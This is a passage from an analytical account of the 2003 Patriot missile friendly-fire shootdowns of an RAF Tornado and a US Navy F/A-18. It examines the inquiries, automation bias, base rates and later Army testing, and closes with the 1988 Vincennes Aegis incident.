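The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked throughout, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. McCarthy explains that the data link normally carries such settings; without it, the crew had to get the codes from somewhere else and type them in. The Board concluded that the lack of codes made the accident more likely. Loading them would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled every IFF mode on the aircraft. If only Mode 4 had failed, a Mode 1 reply could have given the crew the evidence they lacked that the aircraft was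 friendly.

McCarthy describes the battery's isolated operation as a deliberate choice, made to protect nearby troops from Iraqi missiles while the equipment was on its way. That choice was defensible, since ballistic missiles were already landing or being intercepted. Leaving an isolated battery with the same broad criteria and freedom to defend itself as a fully linked one was questionable.

Airspace planning added to the danger. The Board found that the Tornado might have taken a different route if the planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were and where their missiles could reach. The air operations center in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of air defense, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's batteries. Each headquarters had liaison staff, but the Board found a breakdown in planning and communication.

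### Trained to fire early

The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew's training had covered generic threats and had not focused on the weapons Iraq had or on recognizing false alarms. The Ministry of Defence nevertheless describes the crew as fully trained. At the 2006 inquest, the coroner Andrew Walker said that their training had been inadequate and criticized the placing of the battery so close to a busy flight path, according to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006). He called the deaths "entirely avoidable". Both views of the training can be right, because a crew can complete every required course without ever practicing questioning the system's output.

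The Board found that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. A missile homing on a radar keeps coming toward it, but an aircraft on its way to land must at some point level off or turn. A few more seconds of radar data could therefore have distinguished the Tornado from a missile, which the IFF check could not do.

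It is less clear how many seconds the crew could have waited. According to FlightGlobal, the Tornado was 25 kilometers away when the crew destroyed it. If it was flying at 900 kilometers an hour, it would have taken another 100 seconds to reach them. But their missile needed time to reach its target, and if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting too long could have killed them. The crew had to decide based on a symbol, the lack of an IFF reply, and training that treated delay as the dangerous choice, without the flight recorder and witness statements that the Board had when it made its finding.

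### Who launched the missile?

Sources differ on how automatic the launch was. The Ministry of Defence writes that "the Patriot crew launched the missile" and that the crew had to decide whether to engage, which suggests control by consent. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* likewise says soldiers fired on the computer's recommendation.

Other accounts emphasize the system's automation. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic". MIT Technology Review took this to mean that the Army had set its batteries to operate with a high degree of automation, and that an identification error could therefore easily become fatal. Hawley treats the Tornado's loss as a predictable result of the Army's reliance on automatic mode, though he also calls it a permissible self-defense engagement.

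These later accounts mostly concern how the Army ran Patriot in general. None of them establishes which mode this battery was in for this track, and a battery could have been in automatic mode for ballistic missiles while still needing an operator's consent for other targets. The Board had statements from US and British witnesses, and its wording is the most direct evidence about this launch, so it seems more likely than not that a person fired.

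Waiting until the label changed would have saved the Tornado if the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, but not necessarily if it was in automatic mode.

### What the inquiry recommended

The Board made 12 recommendations. The Ministry of Defence published five, including more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between the organizations that planned and managed airspace use. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the Board's work, added three more: that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after takeoff, that the cockpit warning work in every type of IFF failure, and that commanders reexamine the doctrine for liaison and airspace coordination at the air operations center. In 2004, FlightGlobal reported that the RAF planned to fit all its Tornados of this model with newer IFF equipment by mid-2007.

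McCarthy later went further and recommended that the Army review whether Patriot batteries should operate without links where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber threats, match the missile criteria to each theater, and train operators to identify targets independently of the computer.

The Board named Patriot's missile criteria, self-defense rules and crew training as contributory factors, but none of its five published recommendations directly changed any of them. The United States controlled all three, so the Board could only recommend sending its full report to the American investigators and having British liaison officers at US Central Command follow up on what the Americans did.

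## The US Navy F/A-18 shot down by Patriot, 2 April 2003

Just after midnight on 2 April 2003, ten days after the Tornado's loss, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C Hornet, a single-seat fighter, near Karbala in central Iraq. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was flying back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk with another F/A-18. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Navy officials told White's father that White had radioed seeing two missiles launch, which appeared as white flashes in his night-vision equipment. He tried to evade them, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds. White, who was 30, was killed. The other F/A-18 returned safely.

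The battery had fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the officer whose order released the interceptors apparently meant only to ready the launchers. This account of the order comes from Hawley, the Army psychologist whose criticism of automatic mode appears above. Hawley (2007) recounts in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that his team spent much of 2004 reading documents from the official inquiries and interviewing people at Fort Bliss, then the home of Army air defense.

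### Launchers on standby

Hawley writes that after the Tornado's loss, Patriot units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The system would not engage a track until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before the system fired.

They had reason to want one even before the Tornado. Military.com's *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes a log entry from about 12 hours before that shootdown, which records that a battery "auto engaged a spurious track. Missile fired before they could override." Hawley counts 11 engagements by US units in the war, nine of Iraqi missiles and two of friendly aircraft. That count conflicts with the log entry unless an allied battery fired the missile or the Army didn't count the launch.

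Semi-automatic mode would have provided the second look more directly, but Army doctrine called for automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Standby seemed like a compromise, since the computer did the fast work but a person still had to act before a missile could launch.

### An F-16 attacks a Patriot radar

A pilot can't tell whether a Patriot battery's launchers are on standby, because the cockpit's warning equipment detects only the radar. On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which disabled the radar but hurt no one.

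Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reports that the crew had left the battery running automatically so they could take cover. If so, nobody was at the console to veto a launch. The article also says that an Army briefing on lessons from the war advised against automatic operation, and quotes its advice to avoid "autonomous fire units". In Army usage, however, an autonomous unit is one cut off from headquarters, so this advice may have been about communications rather than the engagement mode.

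The Air Force said the pilot did not know the radar belonged to a Patriot, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The article also quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth, who found that many allied pilots considered Patriot more dangerous to them than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile. White was also worried, and shortly before his death he wrote to his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries" (Riggs, 2004, *Blue On Blue*).

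### How neighboring radars can create a missile

Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, was embedded with the Patriot battalion later involved in White's death. In Kuwait before the invasion, he saw a missile symbol appear on the battalion's displays and an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. False missile tracks kept appearing, and Raytheon's on-site trainer could not reproduce them for practice.

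A battery in Jordan had had the same problem before the war, according to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. The U.S. Army information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) confirms that Patriot sites in the region did not share information about such anomalies.

Hawley attributes the false track on 2 April to electromagnetic interference between radars. *Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false ballistic missile trajectories. Postol's interference theory, which probably doesn't explain the Tornado's loss, fits this case better.

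A radar finds the range to an object by timing an echo. The pulse travels out and back at the speed of light, c, so an echo that arrives after a time t gives

range = c × t / 2,

or about 150 meters for each microsecond. Suppose battery A receives an echo of battery B's pulse from an aircraft and treats it as an echo of its own. If B sent the pulse 100 microseconds before A sent its own, A's computer starts the clock too late and places the object 15 kilometers too close. If the gap between the two radars' pulses then changes by 10 microseconds every second, the false object appears to move at 1,500 meters a second relative to the real aircraft. That is a plausible speed for a ballistic missile. The numbers are invented, and real radars have ways of rejecting foreign pulses, but they show how a tiny timing error can turn a fighter into something that seems to fly several times faster.

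Having many Patriot batteries close together made this more likely. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) counts 54 American and allied batteries in eight countries. John Pike, director of the research organization GlobalSecurity.org, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many so close together.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

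US Central Command published a summary of its investigation in December 2004. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's control cabin, which accepted the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

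Agreement between two radars is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose each radar has a 1 in 100 chance of showing a false missile on a given night. If the errors are independent, the chance that both show one on the same night is 1 in 10,000. If interference between the two radars produces both errors, the chance may be close to 1 in 100, and the second report adds almost no evidence to the first.

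Riggs had left the unit by then, but unnamed Army sources told him that the symbol on the display looked more credible than any earlier false track. It had a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point at the position of Echo Battery, the second of the two batteries.

The battalion's tactical director then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the track already met the criteria for firing. Only the launchers' status was preventing the system from firing, so once they were ready, it fired two interceptors without anyone making a further decision.

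The effect of the order depended on a setting that it didn't mention:

| Mode for ballistic missiles | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | No launch until an operator consents |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

While the launchers were on standby, the default in both modes was not to fire, so nothing the battery did would have reminded the director which mode it was in. The difference appeared only when the launchers became ready, and by then the system was already firing. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have had the effect the director intended.

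The precaution of keeping the launchers on standby also changed the human decision. In semi-automatic mode, an operator consents to fire at a particular track, but here the decisive act was a command to make the launchers ready, which named no target and sounded like preparation. The override time described above may not have helped either, because if the countdown ran while the launchers were on standby, no time was left when they became ready.

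Hawley leaves open whether the director didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure what this meant. A briefing could have corrected the first error, but preventing the second would probably have taken a different order or console, such as one that required confirmation before readying a launcher with a target waiting. The Army's 2003 information paper suggests that ignorance was at least possible, since it describes general knowledge of the settings loaded into Patriot at startup, and of their effect on the air battle, as "minimal".

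### Was it really a misunderstanding?

The Central Command summary can be read differently. In the passage NBC News quotes, the command center staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", and the center "ordered the targeted battery to launch status". The Washington Post took this to mean that the center had ordered two missiles launched. On that reading, the director wanted to fire and there was no mode confusion.

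Hawley's version seems more likely, because it gives the words of the order and because the phrase "launch status" fits an order to ready the launchers. The summary also says that the battalion had violated the proper procedures for obtaining launch status, though it doesn't say how. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working, so the inquiries had no complete record to check people's memories against.

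Even a director who understood the mode might have ordered fire a few seconds later, because everyone involved believed that a missile was about to hit Echo Battery. The confusion deprived White of those few seconds, in which somebody might have looked again. Riggs reports that operators could see a track's speed by pressing a tab on the display, but that the interceptors launched before anyone at Echo could do so. Checking the speed might not have exposed the error if the false track's calculated speed was also that of a missile.

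Another battery, about 100 miles to the south, provides the best evidence that checking the data before firing could work. Riggs's sources say that the jet flying with White's also appeared there as a ballistic missile and that the crew received orders to launch. Its officers had more time than Echo's, waited to examine the flight data, and didn't fire. The next day, Echo's display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. Echo had lost contact with the battalion and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held their fire.

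Riggs reports that the Patriots were under weapons free, which he explains as permission for a battalion to launch without higher approval. Doctrine calls that permission engagement authority and treats it separately from weapons control status, so Riggs could mean either one. As with the Tornado, a stricter weapons control status probably wouldn't have prevented the shootdown, because the aircraft was labeled a missile, which gave grounds to fire in self-defense.

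### From a false track to a real aircraft

The interceptors were PAC-3 missiles, which destroy a target by striking it directly and use their own seekers to find it at the end of the flight. Interceptors fired at a target that does not exist should normally hit nothing, but Hawley explains that the seeker, with no ballistic missile to find, found the F/A-18. He doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

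Hawley says White's aircraft was simply in the wrong place at the wrong time. Postol also sees a technical fault. He told MIT Technology Review that an interceptor should search only a limited area, but two of the missiles fired at friendly aircraft made large course corrections to reach them. If he is right, a narrower search might have saved White even after the mistaken launch.

The interference explanation makes the hit less of a coincidence. If the false track came from echoes off White's own aircraft, the echoes came from his direction and only the range was badly wrong, so the interceptors would have flown roughly toward him. This could also explain why Central Command describes the aircraft as misidentified while Hawley describes a false track, since the radar may have calculated a missile's path from an aircraft's real echoes.

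### The recommended reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for failing to terminate the engagement. The board found that he had enough evidence to do so after the launch. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and calls the board's finding "an obvious example of hindsight bias", because the investigators knew the target was friendly when they judged how clear the evidence had been. He adds that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

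The board had a point: Patriot lets operators abort a missile in flight, and an officer in charge of it should be ready to do so. But if White's radio call is a fair guide, the director, who had meant only to ready the launchers, had less than ten seconds to realize that missiles were in the air, reject two matching reports, and order the abort. If the track had been real, aborting would have left Echo Battery undefended. A stronger criticism is that the director gave the original order without making sure what it would do.

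Central Command was more lenient than the board. A spokeswoman told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible, but he objected that nobody had warned Navy and Air Force pilots that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles.

### The Air Force takes away permission to fire

The Air Force had operational control of Patriot units. After White's death, it did not let them fire, even in self-defense, unless its controlling authority specifically approved the shot. According to Trench Art, commanders also barred crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which had proved more reliable.

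The new rule reversed the default permission for ballistic missiles. A battery could not fire unless the Air Force gave permission, even at a missile coming straight at it. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight. For example, a battery that has 40 seconds to launch cannot fire in time if the Air Force takes 60 seconds to answer.

The restriction led to no deaths in that war, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to intercept, but it could have led to many if it had come earlier. The US Army credits Patriot with destroying all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. Including White's aircraft, US units therefore fired at ten tracks labeled as ballistic missiles, of which nine were real. With p at 0.9, the rule from the one-minute case favors firing by default unless losing a friendly aircraft is more than nine times as bad as letting a missile through.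 But the 0.9 covers only the tracks that units fired on. Crews saw hundreds of false missile tracks, so a missile symbol on the display was much less than 90% likely to be a real missile, and a system that fired at every one would have been far more dangerous.

By December 2004, the Army was adding satellite radios to the battalions' control cabins so they could more quickly reach the authority that identified targets and approved fire. It was also changing the software to classify objects better and to match reports from different radars more accurately. Both changes addressed the causes of the accident more directly than a ban on firing did.

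According to Hawley, similar restrictions were still in force in 2017, but current doctrine favors delegation. U.S. Air Force doctrine advises delegating air defense authorities to the lowest practical level that the rules of engagement allow. Under the U.S. Army's 2020 field manual, control of Army air defense fire is based on the joint force commander's directives and on delegated authority. The orders for each operation therefore determine whether a battery must ask permission before firing at a ballistic missile.

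## What the Army learned about trust in Patriot

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how a missile crew can be alert at the right moment. In his email, he described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After the two shootdowns of 2003, he worried that Patriot operators paid too little attention to their displays and had an "absolute trust in automation". The laboratory gave the question to Hawley, whose team called the work the Patriot Vigilance project.

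### The Patriot Vigilance project

The team spent the summer and fall of 2004 reading documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewing people at Fort Bliss, and watching Patriot crews train and operate. Vane wanted to know how Army air defense had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable, and did not want another reconstruction of each operator's actions.

Hawley's causal model starts long before the war, when designers automated Patriot's functions without working out which tasks this left to the operators, whether people could do them, or how to train operators for them. The developers and the Army then failed to deal properly with classification errors found in operational tests. After Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, trusting the system "without question" became part of its crews' culture.

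Training reinforced that culture. Crews learned to fight an air battle much as they learned to set up their equipment, by repeating a fixed routine. They were graded on the routine, so those who performed it well believed they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers at the key consoles in the battery and the battalion. Hawley concludes that these conditions produced automation bias, and that the crews of 2003 did what the Army had trained them to do.

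There is independent evidence that the Army had been warned. A military spokesperson quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* said Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 field evaluation. Patriot again carried out simulated engagements of friendly forces in an April 2002 exercise, less than a year before the war.

If the crews followed their training, telling them to be more vigilant would not have helped much. The project instead recommended that the Army redesign the operators' role so that soldiers, not the software, make the final decision to fire, and that it develop more expert crews. The Army's board of inquiry agreed about the crews, calling Patriot "too lethal" for people "trained to such a limited standard", but it also recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 case.

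Hawley was not neutral, because he had written a paper in 1992 warning the Army about relying on automation in air defense and had argued against using Patriot's automatic mode. He was likely to conclude that he had been right. However, he wrote that warning 11 years before the accidents, so it was not hindsight, and a panel working separately reached similar conclusions.

### The call for more operator control

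That panel, the Defense Science Board task force, spent August 2003 to June 2004 studying Patriot's performance. It considered the missile defense a substantial success, counting eight of the nine engagements of Iraqi missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

The task force found three main faults. The encrypted Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a fix. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar planes did not share a reliable picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, the Army had operated Patriot largely automatically, which would suit a heavy missile attack but did not suit this war.

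The task force wanted operators to have more oversight and control of the system's major actions, in effect moving Patriot from control by veto toward control by consent. The change would require new software, displays and training. Hawley quotes extracts from the task force's classified report that call for a "man-in-the-loop" approach and for training on confusing scenarios with surprises that operators aren't told about in advance.

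Consent alone might not have saved the Tornado, because a person probably did decide to fire at it. An operator who has only the software's label to go on has little reason to refuse. The task force's other proposals, to repair IFF and connect the air defense systems, matter because they would give the operator evidence other than the label.

### How a rare error makes an alarm doubtful

In the 30 days that the Defense Science Board studied, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by single aircraft). Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile it engaged.

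Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about 1 in 20,000, which is the risk a pilot ran on each flight. But US units made only 11 engagements, and 2 of those, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The second figure is closer to what a crew needs to know, because it gives the chance that a target they fire at is friendly.

The two figures are so far apart because there were so many more friendly flights than missiles. Let e be the fraction of friendly flights that the system mislabels as missiles, and assume that it labels all nine real missiles correctly. The probability that a missile alarm is real is then

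p = 9 / (9 + 41,000 × e).

| Friendly flights mislabeled | Expected false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 4,556 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 82% |
| 1 in 41,000 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 in 410,000 | 0.1 | 99% |

About four in five of the system's missile alarms in this war would have been false even if it had labeled 999 of every 1,000 friendly flights correctly. Under the rule from the one-minute case, if both kinds of loss are equally bad, firing by default is the better choice only when the system mislabels fewer than 1 in 4,556 friendly flights. If losing a friendly aircraft is nine times as bad as letting a missile through, the limit is 1 in 41,000.

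These inputs are rough. Some of the 41,000 flights never came near a Patriot battery, while others passed several. The Board notes that with about 60 batteries, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If every battery had observed every flight, the total would be about 2.5 million observations, and two shootdowns would be a rate of less than one per million. The number of missiles is also uncertain. An Army general told Stars and Stripes (*Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*) that Iraq had made about 20 missile attacks, some of which Patriot could not engage. With 20 missiles in the formula instead of nine, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 still means that only 33% of alarms are real.

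The 18% also counts only shots, so it leaves out most of the hundreds of false missile tracks that crews saw. If there were 300 false tracks, only 9 of 309 missile symbols, or about 3%, were real. Almost none of the false tracks led to a launch. Crews may have doubted them, headquarters may have intervened, or the tracks may never have met the criteria for firing. "Absolute trust" therefore seems to overstate how much the crews relied on the system, at least by the end of the war.

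The ratio was even more lopsided for aircraft. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. A crew that knew its target was an aircraft could have been almost certain that it was friendly, but crews could not make that inference when the target was labeled a missile.

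Other authors put the share of friendly fire at 25%. *Machine Failing*, citing Scharre, counts three incidents in 12 engagements. The third incident is the US Air Force F-16's attack on a Patriot radar, in which the Patriot did not fire. Counting that attack as both an incident and an engagement appears to turn 2 in 11 into 3 in 12. This is a reasonable count of friendly fire involving Patriot, but it can't be used to estimate how often Patriot fired at the wrong target.

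### The same errors in later tests

The Army changed Patriot after 2003. Hawley thinks the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right. The Army increased oversight of decisions to fire and taught trainees to query the system for evidence for or against a label.

The Army also developed new software, called Post-Deployment Build 6, and tried out a larger control center at the battalion, similar to the one on an Aegis cruiser, on the premise that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement by themselves. Hawley's team watched the test unit prepare from the fall of 2005 to the summer of 2006. The unit completed its training events without reaching the required level of performance. In the test, crews still engaged friendly forces far too often, and the dropped tracks and lost network links that lead to such errors kept recurring. The Army's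 evaluators concluded that the software required more of operators than the current training standard provided, but the request to release it mostly left out the problem.

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported the same weakness in fiscal year 2013. Training had not prepared operators for complex engagements in the test of Build 7, just as it had not in the two previous tests. This time the Army had also moved many of the unit's experienced operators to deploying units before the test.

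In 2017, Hawley wrote that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Training was not much longer, and soldiers still left the consoles before they were proficient. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Such a crew may have the authority to refuse a launch but no basis for deciding when to do so.

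### Three explanations for the accidents

Researchers disagree about the root cause, and each explanation leads to a different remedy. *Machine Failing* compares three of them.

The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accidents theory holds that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts interact in ways nobody can fully predict, and tight coupling means that each step follows the last so quickly that a small fault spreads before anyone can stop it. If the theory is right, training and better software can make accidents rarer but not eliminate them, and the only sure remedy is to keep such systems out of places where an accident would be intolerable.

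Ding finds that the theory fits the F/A-18 best, because interference between radars created a false missile track. But soldiers in Jordan and Kuwait had seen such tracks before the war, so this was less surprising than the theory implies. The order to ready the launchers is a better example. Commanders had put the launchers on standby as a precaution, and nobody seems to have foreseen that readying them in automatic mode would cause them to fire. The theory fits the Tornado poorly, because testing had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile.

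High-reliability theory is based on organizations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as air traffic control centers, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. They defer to experienced operators, study small failures, and stay wary when things are going well. Patriot units did few of these things in 2003, and Hawley did not think they were high-reliability organizations in 2017 either. He also warns that the model is hard to copy, because several of the organizations that fit it had to build a separate culture, which often put them in conflict with their parent organization.

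Ding objects that even experienced crews would have had too little time and information to overrule the software. This objection is strong in the Tornado case but weaker for the night the F/A-18 was shot down, when officers at another battery checked the flight data on a similar false track and held their fire. Those officers had more time than the battery that fired, however, so the comparison shows only that careful habits help when there is time to use them.

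Ding's own explanation, software development lifecycle theory, concerns decisions made years before a system reaches its users. The Pentagon usually buys software in a "waterfall" sequence of requirements, design, development, testing and deployment. Operators have little say until testing, when major changes are expensive. As a result, displays may be confusing, developers may overlook hazards that any user would have noticed, and known hazards may go uncorrected.

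A Patriot failure in the 1991 Gulf War illustrates the theory. The software had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran, and it caused a battery to miss a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. More contact with crews might have corrected that belief.

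For the 2003 accidents, the best evidence for Ding's theory comes from Hawley's review of 20 years of Patriot tests. Everyone involved assumed that operators would compensate for the software's unreliable classification, but nobody ever tested this. The Army treated soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than as part of the system's performance, so evaluators could set aside human errors as training problems to fix later, and most were never fixed.

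The theory is less convincing on IFF. Ding treats IFF's poor performance as central and attributes the technology to Raytheon. But the Defense Science Board describes identification as a problem beyond Patriot, and the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, which a better development process at Raytheon would not have fixed. The software also left commanders with options. According to McCarthy, the crew of the battery that shot down the Tornado could have entered narrower missile criteria by hand if the battalion had told them to.

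Two of the explanations therefore seem necessary to account for the Tornado's loss. Late feedback from operators helps explain why a known fault stayed in the software, and weak organizational habits explain why crews went to war without a warning about it. The F/A-18's loss involved an interaction that people might have missed even with better habits and better software. The later tests suggest that new software alone was not enough, since the errors returned when the Army gave the software to crews who had not mastered it.

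### Experiments on automation bias

The Vigilance project inferred automation bias from two accidents. Experiments can measure it more directly, because researchers know the right answer and control the advice people receive.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants identified ten aircraft in partly obscured images, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After each initial answer, they usually received a recommendation from a "team member" and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested, and whether its advice was right.

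Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer is not necessarily automation bias, because the advice may be right. Participants also averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to accept help.

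In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516) and the comparison group in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). These totals include trials in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%.

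The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when testing had been extensive and in 4.6% when it was still under way. The public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. West Point selects its students, and the public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used tools such as ChatGPT.

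The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, which would make excessive distrust much more common than excessive trust. This result is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should be about 524 trials with AI advice in total, very close to the 516 they counted. The 44.4% may therefore include many trials in which cadets were already right, agreed with the advice, and had no reason to change their answer.

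Neither experiment closely resembles a Patriot crew's work. The participants formed their own opinion before they received advice, while a Patriot operator sees the label from the start. They also had to answer every time, so the experiments did not measure failures to intervene, which are the main danger in automatic mode. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, participants never got used to an aid that is almost always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more automation bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate. Patriot crews could therefore be more prone to these errors than the cadets were, although the crews have far more practice at their task. The cadet results suggest that automation bias differs between groups and may respond to training.

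Workload is another gap. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) describes two experiments in which people evaluated threats on a simulated combat control system. The first measured how often people correctly identified threats and how often they raised false alarms at four levels of workload. The researchers used these rates to design rules for when the automation should refer a decision to a person, since an operator's judgment may be less accurate when there are many tracks to watch. However, the samples were small, and the researchers discarded data from 10 of the 28 people in the first experiment because those people had completed too few tasks. The measured error rates may therefore leave out the people who coped worst with the workload.

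### When too little trust is the danger

Hawley's warning about too little trust concerns saturation attacks, in which many missiles arrive together. The base-rate formula supports it. If 50 missiles arrive in an hour while 50 friendly aircraft are flying, and the system mislabels 1 aircraft in 1,000, the expected number of false alarms is 0.05, so more than 99.9% of missile alarms are real. At the same error rate, only 18% of missile alarms in Iraq in 2003 would have been real. A crew that learned in Iraq to doubt every missile symbol would make a serious mistake by doing the same in a saturation attack.

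The Defense Science Board expected future wars to be more demanding than the one in Iraq, with Patriot fighting missiles and aircraft at the same time. If 2,000 friendly flights pass the batteries each day and the error rate is again 1 in 1,000, the system will produce two false alarms a day. If 200 missiles also arrive, a crew that trusts every alarm will be right 99% of the time but may still shoot down two friendly aircraft a day. Hawley advises crews to learn from experience when they can rely on the system and when to look again. To do that in this example, they would need a quick way to pick out the two false alarms among 202 alarms, such as a working IFF reply or a second radar's view of the same track.

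## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iran Air Airbus A300 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had the correct altitude, course and civilian transponder code for the airliner, but the crew told the captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending toward the ship, and he gave the order to fire. The mistakes came from the people reading the data, whereas in the Patriot accidents people acted on a machine's mistake.

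The main record is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. The ship's computers had recorded the tracks and many of the operators' button presses, so Fogarty's team could compare what the consoles showed with what the crew remembered.

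### How a captain instructs Aegis

Aegis links a ship's SPY-1 radar to its missiles through computers that maintain the tracks, store their labels and prepare launches. The crew works in the combat information center, where four large screens show a map of the tracks. In 1988 these screens could not show a track's current altitude, so an operator had to select the track and read the altitude on a small text display at a console.

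The captain steers the system in advance with doctrine statements. Each one is an if-then rule: if a track meets certain conditions, the system labels it, alerts an operator, or engages it. One statement active on the Vincennes that morning amounted to this:

if identity is unknown, range is over 30 nautical miles, altitude is over 55,000 feet, and speed is 1,150 to 2,200 knots, label the track "assumed enemy".

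Another statement made the system send IFF queries to tracks once a minute. A third was set to alert an operator to any inbound aircraft between 15 and 30 miles away. Fogarty records that no track set off an alert during the engagement, even though the airliner flew through that band.

The mode determines how much the system does without a person. Paul Scharre describes four modes in *Army of None* (2018). In manual mode, people carry out each step. Semi-Auto automates some of the steps and Auto SM automates more, but both are semi-automatic because a person must still act before a missile launches. In Auto-Special, the system fires at any track that meets an active doctrine statement unless someone stops it. The crew can stop all firing with the fire inhibit switch, a key-operated control that cuts off the weapons in hardware, whatever the software is doing. The 1988 system may have differed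 in detail.

Doctrine statements let a captain authorize automatic fire against only some targets, such as fast, sea-skimming missiles from one direction, while every other target still needs consent. This partly answers Hawley's complaint that Patriot's automatic mode is all-or-none, but the captain has to foresee which targets the ship can safely fire at automatically.

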